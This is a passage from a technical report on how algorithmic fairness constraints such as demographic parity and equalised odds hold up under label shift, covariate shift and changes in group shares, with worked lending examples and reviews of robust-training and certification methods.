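T can differ from S in ways other than a growing share of adversarial prompts. For a lender, the incomes of applicants, the share who repay, or the relative sizes of the groups may change. If the lender knows which of these has changed, it can sometimes tell whether its limit still holds without waiting for new repayment data.

### Three kinds of shift

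As before, X is an applicant's features, Y is the repayment label and G is the group. The joint distribution of records, Pr(X, Y, G), factors in several ways. Raab uses three of these factorisations, and in each he lets one factor change and holds the rest fixed. His examples concern a model that diagnoses Covid-19 from blood measurements.

- Label shift changes Pr(Y | G) in the product Pr(G) · Pr(Y | G) · Pr(X | Y, G). Infection becomes more common in some groups, but infected people's blood looks the same as before.
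- Covariate shift changes Pr(X | G) in the product Pr(G) · Pr(X | G) · Pr(Y | X, G). Clinics stop testing people without symptoms, so some blood results become rarer, but each result still indicates the same chance of infection.
- A change in group shares alters Pr(G) in the product Pr(G) · Pr(X, Y | G). Members of one group boycott testing, whether or not they are ill.

Label shift and covariate shift rarely describe the same change. When infection becomes more common, a patient with a given blood result is more likely to be infected, so label shift alters Pr(Y | X, G), which covariate shift holds fixed. Some changes fit none of the three. For example, a new variant might spread faster in one group and also affect the blood differently.

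### When the share of qualified people changes

Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups, a and b, would repay. The model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, so it approves 50% of each group. Equalised odds and demographic parity both hold. Label shift then reduces the share of group b who would repay to 32%.

A group's true positive rate (TPR) is an average over the people who would repay:

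TPR = sum over x of Pr(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, G) · Pr(X = x | Y = 1, G)

The first factor depends only on the model, which has not changed, and the second stays fixed under label shift. The same argument with Y = 0 covers the false positive rate (FPR). Neither rate changes in any group, so equalised odds carries over exactly.

The approval rate is a mixture of the two. If π is the share of the group who would repay, then

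approval rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR = FPR + π · (TPR − FPR)

Group b's positive prediction rate is now 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.6, or about 39%. Group a's is still 50%, so the demographic parity gap has grown from zero to 11 percentage points.

Asiaee and Aryan prove both results for what they call group-conditional prior probability shift, which is label shift that may affect each group differently. They also show that a useful classifier can almost never satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift. Approval rates that were equal stay equal only if

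(change in π_a) · (TPR_a − FPR_a) = (change in π_b) · (TPR_b − FPR_b)

They remark that parity also survives when π changes by the same proportion in both groups, but this does not follow from the equation. Suppose π, the share who would repay, is 60% in group a and 40% in group b. Group a has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 20%, and group b has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%, so both approval rates are 50%. If a recession halves both values of π, the approval rates fall to 35% and 40%, and parity is lost. If both values fall by ten points, both approval rates are 45%, and parity holds.

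Predictive parity, which requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group, can also fail under label shift. In the first example, 80% of approved applicants in each group repay before the shift. After it, only 65% of those in group b repay, even though equalised odds still holds.

In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the equalised-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however large the shift, while the demographic-parity gap rose from near zero to over 0.2, close to the formula's prediction. They also used three real datasets, but created the shifts by resampling records so that Pr(X | Y, G) stayed fixed. The experiments therefore confirm the algebra but don't show how often real changes leave Pr(X | Y, G) fixed.

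Lending gives a reason for doubt. In a recession, some people with good records lose their jobs and default, so the average defaulter looks more creditworthy on paper than before. The model approves more defaulters, so the false positive rate rises. If the layoffs affect one group more than the other, equalised odds fails.

### A covariate shift that breaks equalised odds

Suppose the model uses only income. It approves applicants with high incomes, 80% of whom repay, and refuses those with low incomes, 20% of whom would repay. Half of each group has a high income, which gives the same starting rates as before. Then wages fall in the industry where most of group b works, and only 20% of group b still has a high income. People at each income level are still as likely to repay as they were before wages fell.

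| Group b | Would repay | Approved | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| After label shift | 32% | 39% | 80% | 20% |
| After covariate shift | 32% | 20% | 50% | 6% |

After the covariate shift, 16% of group b are high-income applicants who would repay, and another 16% are low-income applicants who would repay. The model approves only the high-income ones, so it now misses half the people in group b who would repay, while it still misses a fifth in group a. Each shift reduces the share of group b who would repay to 32%, so the lender can't tell from that share alone whether equalised odds still holds.

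Covariate shift can also break equalised odds without breaking demographic parity. Suppose the low-income half of group b moves up to a middle income band. The model also refuses everyone in this band, although half of them would repay. The approval rate stays at 50%, but the true positive rate falls from 80% to 62%.

A change in group shares does not affect any rate within a group, so all definitions that compare groups with each other survive it. A constraint on an average over everybody, such as a language model's rate of harmful responses, does not survive it. The version of demographic parity that Agarwal and colleagues use also fails to survive, because it compares each group with the overall approval rate. If two groups of equal size have approval rates of 50% and 40%, each is five points from the overall rate of 45%. If the first group grows to 80% of applicants, the overall rate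 rises to 48%, and the second group is eight points away from it even though the model treats everyone as before.

| Constraint | Group shares change | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity between groups | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Equalised odds | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
| Predictive parity | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Average over everybody | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

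### Choosing features so that the constraint carries over

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, give conditions that also cover combinations of these shifts. The developer draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and adds a variable C for the place or time that a record comes from. Arrows from C mark what differs between S and T. The developer then looks for a set of features F that satisfies two conditions:

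- For accuracy to carry over, Y must be independent of C given F. People with the same features then have the same chance of repaying in S and T.
- For demographic parity to carry over, F must be independent of C given G. For equalised odds, F must be independent of C given both Y and G.

The condition for equalised odds is the label-shift assumption applied only to the features that the model uses. A developer can therefore sometimes satisfy it by leaving a feature out of the model.

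Their example is a model that diagnoses flu from age group, exposure risk and body temperature, where the fairness constraint is equalised odds across age groups. Clinics differ in their mix of ages and in how well they measure temperature. In simulations, a model with all three features lost accuracy as the clinics diverged. Leaving out temperature kept accuracy stable but made the model less fair. Leaving it out and training with the constraint kept accuracy stable and unfairness low. When the clinics differed only a little, leaving out temperature reduced accuracy unnecessarily.

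Singh and colleagues also tried the method on hospital records of about 24,000 patients, predicting acute kidney injury with equalised odds between men and women. They reduced the share of women in the training data from 40% to 25% and deleted the result of one blood test from half the target records. In models that did not use that test, adding the constraint reduced the violation on the target data by 47% and the accuracy measure by 0.8%. Both shifts were artificial, and the imputed values for the deleted test may have affected the comparison with models that used the test.

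If the model uses group membership as a feature, the only shift that satisfies both conditions is a change in each group's share of applicants. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an applicant with given features repays are the group's overall odds of repaying, multiplied by a factor that depends on how common those features are among the group's members who repay and those who default. The accuracy condition fixes the applicant's odds and the equalised-odds condition fixes the factor, so the group's overall odds can't change either.

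Singh and colleagues therefore exclude shifts in direct causes of the outcome, such as the fall in incomes in the lending example. If no set of features qualifies, their algorithm returns no solution. The developer also has to trust the causal graph, because only the condition for demographic parity can be tested without labelled data from T.

### When a fairness constraint improves accuracy on the target

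A constraint usually raises the average loss on S, but it may raise or lower the average loss on T, as Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues show in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020). They study a constraint that requires equal average loss in both groups, and they assume that each model's average loss within a given group is the same in S and T, so that only group shares matter.

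Suppose the unconstrained model has an average loss of 0.10 in the majority group and 0.30 in the minority group, and the constrained model has 0.16 in both. If the majority makes up 90% of S, the unconstrained model has an overall loss of 0.12 and looks better. If the groups are equal in size in T, its loss there is 0.20 and the constrained model is better. The constraint raises the loss on T when the majority's share there is above

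(minority loss without constraint − loss with constraint) / (minority loss without constraint − majority loss without constraint)

which is 0.14/0.20, or 70%. If the constrained model had a loss of 0.32 in both groups, it would be worse for everyone and the constraint would raise the loss for any mix. This can happen when the only way to equalise the groups is to treat both badly.

Enforcing equalised odds on biased data can even recover the best possible model for T. This happens if that model itself satisfies equalised odds, the losses for each combination of group and label are the same in S and T, and S and T have the same overall share of each label. Maity and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS reoffending data, with four groups defined by sex and race. They created the target data by resampling the test records so that the groups were equally represented, and repeated the experiment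 100 times.

| Model | Accuracy on data like S | Accuracy on resampled T |
|---|---|---|
| Loose limit on equalised odds | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Tight limit on equalised odds | 66.0% | 65.2% |

A developer who tested only on data from S would have concluded that the tight limit reduced accuracy. On the target data, where the minority groups counted for more, it increased accuracy by 1.8 points.

### Transfer in real data

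The most detailed measurements use American census surveys. Ding, Hardt and colleagues built five prediction tasks from these surveys in *Retiring Adult* (2021), such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each task has a separate dataset for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, or 255 in total. The income task has 1.66 million records for 2018 alone.

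When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness changed unpredictably, and either could get better or worse. Over time, fairness measures were more stable than accuracy, with or without a fairness method, which surprised them. These results suggest that a constraint is more likely to be violated when a model is reused in another state than when it is reused in the same state a few years later. However, all the data come from years of steady economic growth, so they are weak evidence about recessions.

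Chen and colleagues used about 1.6 million of these records to measure which factor had moved. Their classifiers predicted the same $50,000 threshold, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained models for single states, then tested them in other states in the same year, or in the same state four years later. A statistical test gave each variable a score for how much it had shifted:

| Comparison | Features | Income label |
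|---|---|---|
| Between states | 0.03 to 0.26 for the four that shifted most | 0.0001 |
| 2014 to 2018, same state | Below 0.01 | 0.1 |

Differences between states looked like covariate shift, with race the feature that shifted most, and changes over time looked like label shift. If so, equalised odds should hold better over time than across states. Demographic parity can drift in both cases, and Chen and colleagues found that violations of it increased when they reused 2014 models on 2018 data.

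Label shift is only an approximation here. The threshold stayed at $50,000 while wages rose, so people in more modest jobs crossed it, and the features of those above it probably changed too. Ding and colleagues report that in Adult, an older census dataset used in more than 300 fairness papers, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income in 1994 and the 89th percentile among women. When they varied the threshold, the size of the fairness violations and the effectiveness of the remedies changed considerably. Results from Adult may therefore not apply even to the same task in a later year.

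In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) used conditional independence tests to identify what had changed in two medical applications. Such a test can check, for example, whether patients in the same group with the same diagnosis have different features at different hospitals. If they do, the change is not pure label shift. Schrouff and colleagues found that the real shifts were more complex than the research literature often assumes, and they stress that whether a remedy works depends strongly on the structure of the shift. Results that assume only one factor changes, including the result that equalised odds survives exactly, are therefore less useful in practice.

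### Checking a deployed model

A lender can check its constraint in four steps, keeping the model and the definition of V fixed throughout:

1. Draw a random sample of recent applications and compare the group shares with those in S.
2. Compare the features within each group. One way is to train a second classifier to tell old applications from new ones. If it does clearly better than chance on fresh records, the features have shifted.
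3. When repayment data arrive, compare the share who repay in each group. Then compare the features of people with the same outcome, and the outcomes of people with the same features. Stable features given the outcome point to label shift, and stable outcomes given the features point to covariate shift.
4. Measure V on the new labelled records, with a margin for sampling error.

Only the last step shows whether the limit holds, but the others help the lender choose a remedy. If label shift has caused the model to violate demographic parity, new cut-off scores may be enough. If people with the same features now repay at a different rate, the lender probably needs to retrain the model.

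Measuring equalised odds again is harder for a lender than for a hospital that eventually learns every patient's diagnosis. The lender sees repayments only from people it approved, and among them the true positive rate is 100% by construction. To estimate the rate among all applicants, it can also approve a small random sample of those the model refuses. Suppose the model approves 500 of 1,000 applicants and 400 of them repay. The lender also approves a random 50 of the 500 refused applicants, and 10 of those repay. This suggests that about 100 of the 500 would have repaid, so the estimated true positive rate is 400 out of 400 + 100, or 80%. With a sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 89%, so checking a tight limit requires many more of these loans.

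### When labels arrive late

Demographic parity doesn't depend on labels, so the lender can measure it as soon as it makes its decisions. It may have to wait years for repayments before it can measure equalised odds or accuracy, and until then it has to assume which factor changed.

If the lender assumes label shift, it can turn the approval-rate formula round:

π = (approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

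The two error rates come from S and the approval rate from new applications. In the earlier example, group b's approval rate fell to 39.2%, which gives π = 0.192/0.6 = 32%, the correct answer. Asiaee and Aryan use this approach, or an iterative alternative, as the first step in restoring demographic parity without new labels. They then correct each applicant's predicted chance of repaying. For example, an applicant in group b with a predicted chance of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. The group's odds of repaying have fallen from 1 to 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47, so the applicant's odds fall to 1.9 to 1, a chance of about 65%. Finally, they choose a cut-off for each group so that the approval rates match.

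In one simulation, the share of positives rose from 30% to 50% in one group and fell from 50% to 30% in the other. The original model had a parity gap of 0.106 on the new data. The full method reduced the gap to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about two points. Choosing new cut-offs without correcting the predictions did nearly as well, with a gap of 0.023. Restoring parity raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15, so a lender with limits on both gaps would have met the parity limit but violated the equalised-odds limit.

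If the lender assumes covariate shift instead, it can weight each old record by the new frequency of its features divided by their old frequency. In the income example, high earners fell from 50% to 20% of group b, so they get a weight of 0.4, while low earners get 1.6. Of 1,000 old applicants in the group, 400 high earners and 100 low earners repaid. After weighting, both counts become 160, which gives the correct true positive rate of 50%. Singh and colleagues use similar weights to estimate accuracy on T.

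Each method gives a wrong answer when the other kind of shift has occurred. After the covariate shift, group b's approval rate is 20%, and the label-shift formula estimates that nobody in the group would repay. After the label shift, the weighting method estimates a true positive rate of 72% when the actual rate is 80%. Sometimes the estimate of π falls below 0 or above 1, which rules out label shift unless sampling error explains it. Otherwise, the lender can check repayment among high earners in group b, which is still 80% after the covariate shift but only 65% after the label shift. The lender approves these applicants anyway, and 100 outcomes are usually enough to tell the two shifts apart, because the standard error is between four and five points.

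### When nobody records group membership

Asiaee and Aryan's method requires data on each new applicant's group, as does measuring any group constraint directly. Some lenders do not collect this information. The weighting method can still work if the old records include it, because the weights can depend on the other features alone. This also requires that people with the same features are as likely as before to belong to each group. Chen and colleagues cite 2019 work by Coston and colleagues on demographic parity under covariate shift when the classifier has no access to group membership.

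A lender might also guess each applicant's group from the other features. Wrong guesses usually make the measured gap smaller than the true one. Suppose the groups are equal in size, 20% of the guesses in each are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to approval. Each guessed group then contains 80% of one real group and 20% of the other, so the measured gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true one. A real gap of ten points looks like six. The lender could correct for this by dividing by 0.6, but the error rate comes from older data and may have shifted as well. If the errors are related to approval, the measured gap can also be too large. Asking a random sample of new applicants to state their group avoids guessing, although the people who decline to answer may differ from those who agree.

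## Training a constraint to hold over a range of distributions

The checks in the last section start after the data have changed. Before deployment, a lender can instead ask how high V could go if the data changed by no more than a stated amount. This is the worst-case violation:

V_max(θ, ρ) = the largest V(θ, T) over all T with d(T, S) ≤ ρ

Here d is a distance between distributions, and the radius ρ is the largest shift the lender wants to allow for. If V_max is at most ε, the model meets its limit on every distribution within the radius, so the lender doesn't need to know which of them it will face. Assuming a fixed distribution amounts to choosing ρ = 0, which leaves only S and makes V_max the ordinary V.

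Chen and colleagues use this definition with a separate radius for each group. Raab calls such results "adversarial bounds" because they are calculated for the T that an opponent would choose.

### A bound for any average

The simplest bound applies when V is the average of a quantity v between 0 and 1, such as a rate of harmful responses. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

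TV(S, T) = ½ · (sum over z of |T(z) − S(z)|)

V can then rise by at most this distance:

V(θ, T) ≤ V(θ, S) + TV(S, T)

This follows from writing the change in V as the sum over z of v(z) · (T(z) − S(z)). Examples that become rarer add zero or less to this sum. Examples that become more common add at most T(z) − S(z) each, because v is at most 1. Since probabilities sum to 1, the total increase in probability equals the total decrease, and this total is TV(S, T).

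The language model from the earlier example violates its policy on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 30% of adversarial ones. With 2% adversarial prompts, its violation rate V is 0.7%, so the bound guarantees a 5% limit up to a distance of 0.043. If the adversarial share rises to 20%, the distance is 0.18 and the bound is 18.7%, about three times the true rate of 6.1%. The bound is loose because it covers the case where every new prompt causes a violation. If the developer assumes that the violation rates on ordinary and adversarial prompts stay fixed, V can rise by at most 0.18 × (0.3 − 0.001) = 0.054, which equals the true increase.

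The gap between two groups' approval rates can grow by the sum of the two groups' distances, because one rate may rise while the other falls.

### Demographic parity under label shift

Chen and colleagues derive a tighter bound for label shift. They call the share of qualified people in a group the qualification rate. For group g, write it as π_g, and let J_g be the gap between the group's true and false positive rates, TPR_g − FPR_g. In this notation, the approval-rate formula from the last section is

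r_g = FPR_g + π_g · J_g

Only π_g changes under label shift, so if it moves by at most ρ_g, the approval rate moves by at most ρ_g · |J_g|. Now let V be the sum of the gaps |r_g − r_h| over all pairs of groups. Each gap grows by at most the sum of the movements of its two rates, and each group belongs to k − 1 pairs, where k is the number of groups. Adding up gives

V(θ, T) ≤ V(θ, S) + (k − 1) · (sum over g of ρ_g · |J_g|)

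The factor k − 1 is correct only if V includes each pair once. Chen and colleagues write V as a sum over all g and h, which could be read as including each pair twice. The factor would then have to be 2(k − 1).

Suppose two groups both have a true positive rate of 0.8, a false positive rate of 0.2 and a qualification rate of 0.5. The model approves half of each group, so V is zero. If each qualification rate can move by 0.1, the bound is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12.

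| Qualification rates in T | Approval rates | Actual gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 56% and 44% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 56% and 56% | 0 | 0.12 |

The bound is exact when the groups move in opposite directions and too high when they move together, because the formula includes the size of each change but not its direction. With three or more groups, it is always too high, since at least two of the rates must move in the same direction. For three groups like these, the bound is 0.36, but the worst possible sum of gaps is 0.24.

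Accurate classifiers have looser guarantees because J measures how closely approvals follow qualifications. A perfect classifier has J = 1, so its approval rates differ between groups by exactly as much as the qualification rates do. A classifier that decides at random has J = 0, and its approval rates do not change when qualification rates do. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guarantees that fairness will transfer. The trade-off applies only to demographic parity, because equalised odds holds under label shift at any level of accuracy.

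### Demographic parity under covariate shift

For covariate shift, Chen and colleagues use the weights from the last section, new frequency over old, for each group separately. Write the weight for features x as ω(x). The change in the group's approval rate equals the covariance, measured on S, between this weight and the probability of approval. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so

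change in r_g ≤ √(r_g · (1 − r_g)) · (standard deviation of ω)

The gap between two groups can grow by the sum of their two terms.

In the earlier example of falling incomes in group b, the weights of 0.4 and 1.6 have a standard deviation of 0.6. The model approved 50% of the group, which gives a bound of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The approval rate fell by 30 points, from 50% to 20%. The bound is exact here because the model decides on income, the feature that shifted. If the weights varied just as much by home region, and region were unrelated to approval, the bound would still be 0.3 but the approval rate would not change.

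The bound is highest for approval rates near 50%. If the model had approved only 5% of the group, the same weights would give a bound of 0.13.

The variance of ω is the chi-square divergence, which Xue and colleagues used to allow for sampling error. For 2,000 records and 95% confidence, their radius was about 0.0014. The fall in incomes has a divergence of 0.36, more than 250 times as large. A margin for sampling error therefore gives almost no protection against a shift of this size.

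Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on models trained on American census data. For models trained on 2014 data and reused in the same state in 2018, the label-shift bound exceeded the actual change in the demographic-parity gap but was of the same order of magnitude. For models moved between states, the covariate-shift bound on demographic parity was useful only for some cut-off scores. A similar bound for equal opportunity did better, and was tightest for accurate models. These results are encouraging, since real shifts fit neither assumption exactly. But the researchers had data from both sides of each shift, so they tested the formulas, not anyone's ability to predict the size of a shift.

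The two bounds can't simply be added when both kinds of shift occur, because the label-shift bound uses the true and false positive rates from S, and a covariate shift can change those rates.

### Training against the worst case

A developer can put the worst-case violation into the training problem:

minimise L(θ, S) over θ, subject to V_max(θ, ρ) ≤ ε

This is an example of distributionally robust optimisation, which has a min-max form. The inner problem is to find the distribution T on which the current model does worst, and the outer problem is to adjust the model to do better on that T. This is generally hard to solve for neural networks, so most methods look for a formula to replace the inner problem.

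The label-shift bound supplies such a formula for two groups. The constraint becomes

|r_a − r_b| + ρ_a · |J_a| + ρ_b · |J_b| ≤ ε

Suppose half of each group is qualified and the lender will accept a gap of five points. Its best model has J = 0.6 for both groups and is 80% accurate. If both groups may shift by the same amount, even a model with no gap on S must have J no higher than 0.05/(2ρ). With half the applicants qualified, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so the radius directly limits accuracy:

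| Allowed change in each qualification rate | Highest J allowed | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.83 | 80% (no loss) |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 75% |
| 10 points | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 20 points | 0.125 | 56% |

Allowing for ten-point changes leaves a model only slightly better than a coin toss, but most of this loss of accuracy comes from letting the groups move in opposite directions. If the lender has good reason to think the two changes will never differ by more than two points, the original model's gap is at most 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012, and the lender can keep all of its accuracy. Which combinations of shifts a developer includes can therefore matter more than the maximum size of the shifts.

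### Balls around the model's decisions

In *Dr. FERMI*, Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023) do not specify the kind of shift. They measure unfairness by how strongly the model's decisions depend on group membership. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, this measure is the square of the correlation c between group and decision. Approval rates of 80% and 40% in groups of equal size give c = 0.41 and c² = 0.17. In one version of the method, the worst case within a radius ρ is (c + ρ)², so a radius of 0.1 raises the measure to 0.26. The developer adds this worst case to the loss with a fixed weight.

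A formula replaces the inner problem, so the robust term adds little computation. In one comparison, training took 692 seconds with the term and 641 seconds without it.

The main experiment used census data to predict who has a high income, with four groups defined by sex and race. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn trained every model on data from California until its violation of equal opportunity there was 0.02, then tested it on data from all 50 states. The table gives the averages over the states. L1 and L2 are two ways of measuring distance in the ball.

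| Method | Accuracy | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| No robust term | 70.22% | 0.0512 |
| Robust fairness, L1 | 70.09% | 0.0392 |
| Robust fairness, L2 | 69.71% | 0.0346 |
| Robust fairness (L2) and robust loss | 70.26% | 0.0429 |

The L2 version cut the average increase in violation from 0.031 to 0.015 and lowered accuracy by half a point. The last method also trains the loss against a worst case by concentrating on the examples with the highest losses. It did slightly better than the non-robust method on both measures, so robustness doesn't have to reduce accuracy in new places. But if 0.02 had been a legal limit, all four methods would have exceeded it on average. The L2 version probably exceeded it in nearly every state, since its standard deviation across states was only 0.005.

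Baharlouei and Razaviyayn also state a theorem that for any shift, some choice of weight and radius brings the violation of demographic parity on T below any chosen level. The income cut-off example at the start of the report contradicts it. On S, 60% of each group earned enough for approval, so c was zero and the robust term had its lowest possible value, ρ². If the cut-off is also the most accurate rule, training selects it for every weight and every radius, and the approval rates still become 60% and 40% when the employer closes. The proof shows that a heavy weight makes c² small on S, but then uses that small value as a bound on the worst case in the ball, which is never below ρ².

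The underlying difficulty is that the ball surrounds the model's decision rates instead of the data, so it has the same radius for a model that relies on a volatile feature, such as wages in one industry, as for a model that uses stable ones. Training can't select for the stable model if both look equally fair on S, and a fairness term has little to correct when S shows little disparity. This may help explain why they found that models trained in Utah, which had the largest initial violation of any state, stayed fairer elsewhere than models trained in Virginia, which had the smallest.

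Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn (2023), in *f-FERM*, start from the constrained problem with an explicit limit on the worst case, but replace the limit with a fixed weight because the constraint is not convex, so the lender again has to guess the weight. They offer a wider choice of measures of dependence and two ways to handle the inner problem:

- For small shifts, they approximate the worst case by a straight line. The robust term is ρ times the steepness of the unfairness measure at S. This approximation is reliable only near S.
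- For large shifts, they compare the actual frequency of each combination of group and decision with the frequency it would have if decisions did not depend on group. They add ρ to every actual frequency and subtract ρ from every comparison frequency.

The version for large shifts is fast but very pessimistic, because the altered frequencies no longer sum to 1. Suppose a model approves half of each of two equal groups, so each of the four combinations of group and decision has a frequency of 0.25. With ρ = 0.05, the calculation compares 0.30 with 0.20 for every combination. The resulting KL divergence is 0.49, although the model is perfectly fair on S. Without an allowance for shift, a model that approved 80% of one group and 40% of the other would score only 0.09. The term can still rank models during training, but its value doesn't indicate how unfair the model could become.

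In one test, Baharlouei and colleagues flipped the recorded gender of between 1% and 20% of people in the Adult dataset and trained each model to 80% accuracy. Both versions of their method had smaller demographic-parity gaps than the earlier methods, and the version for small shifts had the smallest. When they trained on data from one state and tested on all 50, the version for large shifts was fairer and the one for small shifts was more accurate.

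### Balls around the data

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, place the ball around the data and use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far records have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A small pay cut for everyone is a small shift in Wasserstein distance, but it could be the largest possible shift in total variation if no one in T had exactly the same income as anyone in S.

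In the strictest version, every applicant's features can change by at most ρ, so the worst case depends on the applicants near the cut-off. Suppose a model approves 50% of group a and 49% of group b. If 4% of group a are just below the cut-off and 3% of group b are just above it, and a change of size ρ could move them all across, the approval rates could become 54% and 46%. The gap would rise from one percentage point to eight. A model with the same gap on S but few applicants near its cut-off would be safer, but a ball around the decision rates does not distinguish between the two models.

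Ehyaei and colleagues use the worst case both to audit an existing model and to constrain training. They prove that for any positive tolerance, some model that doesn't treat everyone the same satisfies the robust constraint, though that model may be inaccurate. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the robust solution approaches the ordinary constrained solution as ρ shrinks to zero.

The distance is infinite for any change to recorded groups or labels, so every distribution in the ball has the same group shares and qualification rates as S. Label shift therefore lies outside the ball however large ρ is. This is a serious gap for demographic parity. In the label-shift example, qualification rates of 60% and 40% produced a 12-point difference in approvals, and no certificate of this kind would have covered it.

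The omission doesn't matter for equalised odds, which doesn't depend on group shares or qualification rates. A Wasserstein certificate for equalised odds therefore also covers any change in them, provided the features stay within the radius.

### Using information about the target

A developer who knows something about T can replace part of the guess with data. Shifty, a method Giguere and colleagues published in 2022, extends Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian approach to cases where only the sizes of demographic subgroups change.

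The worst case is simple to calculate for a limit on a single rate. The earlier model makes unacceptable decisions about 1% of salaried applicants and 11% of self-employed ones, so if s is the self-employed share, the overall rate is 0.01 + 0.10 · s. This is linear in s, so the worst case over any range of shares is at one end. If the lender expects s to be between 5% and 30%, the worst rate is 4%, and the model meets a 5% limit. It would still meet the limit up to a share of 40%. In practice, the lender would use an upper confidence bound for each subgroup's rate. The lender does not need any applicants from T, only a believable range for the shares, perhaps from a census.

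Other methods use unlabelled records from T, so the developer can estimate the weights ω from new applications, as in the last section, instead of bounding them. This still assumes that people with the same features repay at the same rate as before. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn cite an example by Rezaei and colleagues (2021), who train a fair classifier against a worst case under covariate shift.

A few labelled records from T can support a guarantee without a radius. Neyman–Pearson classification minimises one type of error while keeping the other below a limit. Suppose the lender wants to approve as many good applicants as possible but no more than 5% of those who would default. It can train a scoring model on S, then sample n defaulters from T and set the cut-off just above their highest score. This cut-off lets through more than 5% of all defaulters in T only if none of the n sampled defaulters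 scored in the top 5%. The probability of that is at most 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% for n = 59.

So 59 defaulters are enough for 95% confidence, whatever the shift from S to T. If the shift makes the scoring model worse, the lender will refuse more good applicants, but the limit will still hold. The rule is conservative, since on average it approves only about one defaulter in 60. The sample must also represent all defaulters in T, so the lender would have to lend to people its current model refuses, and each defaulter it finds this way is a bad loan. A limit on the gap between groups would need separate samples from each group.

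| Approach | Shift covered | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Label-shift bound | Changes in qualification rates | The largest change for each group |
| Ball around decision rates | None in particular | A weight and a radius |
| Wasserstein ball | Changes in features within each group and label | A radius in units of the features |
| Range of subgroup shares | Changes in subgroup sizes | A range for each share |
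| Estimated weights | Covariate shift | Unlabelled records from T |
| Cut-off set on T | Any shift | A small labelled sample from T |

### Choosing the radius

Unless the developer has data from T, all these guarantees apply only if the shift is no larger than ρ. A fair objection is that nobody knows how large the shift will be. If ρ is too small, the guarantee does not cover the real shift. If ρ is too large, the model may be useless, like the 56% accurate one in the lending example. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn acknowledge that a large radius can produce poor accuracy. The proof of their theorem relies on a model that ignores its inputs and answers at random, which shows that a model can meet a fairness guarantee with little accuracy.

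Their procedure for choosing ρ illustrates the problem. They try ten radii from 0.01 to 10, together with eight weights. If they have a sample from the target, they pick the combination that does best on it. Otherwise they use records from S, preferably with minority groups oversampled to imitate a shift. Tuning on target data is sensible, but then the developer already has some of the information the radius was supposed to replace. Tuning on altered source data prepares the model for the shifts the developer thought to imitate.

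One way to choose the radius is to base it on past shifts. Suppose a lender has records of ten yearly changes in each group's qualification rate, and the largest was four points. If next year's change is drawn from the same distribution as the earlier ones, the chance that it will exceed all ten in a given group is one in eleven. This assumption is weaker than S = T because it allows the data to change, as long as the size of the changes remains typical. But it still assumes stability, and changes recorded over ten years of steady growth would be a poor guide to those in a recession.

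Another reply is to calculate the radius instead of choosing it. Suppose a model has a gap of one point on S, J = 0.6 in both groups and a limit of five points. The label-shift bound guarantees that the gap stays within the limit as long as neither group's qualification rate changes by more than (0.05 − 0.01)/1.2, or 3.3 points. The lender can publish that number with the model, and people who know the local economy can judge whether it is enough. If repayment data later show a larger change, the lender knows that the guarantee no longer holds. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that fairness guarantees should come with bounds on their robustness, just as measurements come with error bars, and that developers should use these bounds to identify risky deployments in advance.

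This reply seems strongest to me because it doesn't require anyone to predict the shift. It also answers the objection that a guessed radius is arbitrary. A developer who ignores shift has chosen ρ = 0, which is almost certainly too small. However, a calculated radius only shows how fragile a model is. If the radius is 3.3 points and the lender's region often sees changes of ten points, the lender still has to give up accuracy, adopt a different constraint or plan to update the model.

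A more serious weakness is that even a large radius may cover the wrong kind of shift. The lender can reduce this risk by combining ranges. Suppose a Wasserstein audit finds that changes in features could move each group's true positive rate between 0.77 and 0.83, and its false positive rate between 0.17 and 0.23. If qualification rates can also range from 0.4 to 0.6, the highest approval rate is 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.23 = 0.59, and the lowest is 0.4 × 0.77 + 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.41. The gap between groups' approval rates could therefore reach 18 points, compared with 12 for label shift alone. The guarantee covers both kinds of shift, but few lenders would accept such a loose limit.

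## Updating a model whose decisions change the data

A radius limits how far the data may move, whatever the cause, but the model itself causes some of the movement. If a lender charges a borrower a high interest rate because its model expects a default, the high rate makes a default more likely. Unlike a recession, the interest rate is a cause of data shift that the lender controls.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The fixed-distribution assumption amounts to saying that D(θ) is the same for every θ. Without it, the lender's problem becomes

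minimise L(θ, D(θ)) over θ, subject to V(θ, D(θ)) ≤ ε

Ordinary training ignores the second θ in each term. It looks for the best model on data that an earlier model produced.

### Stable models and optimal models

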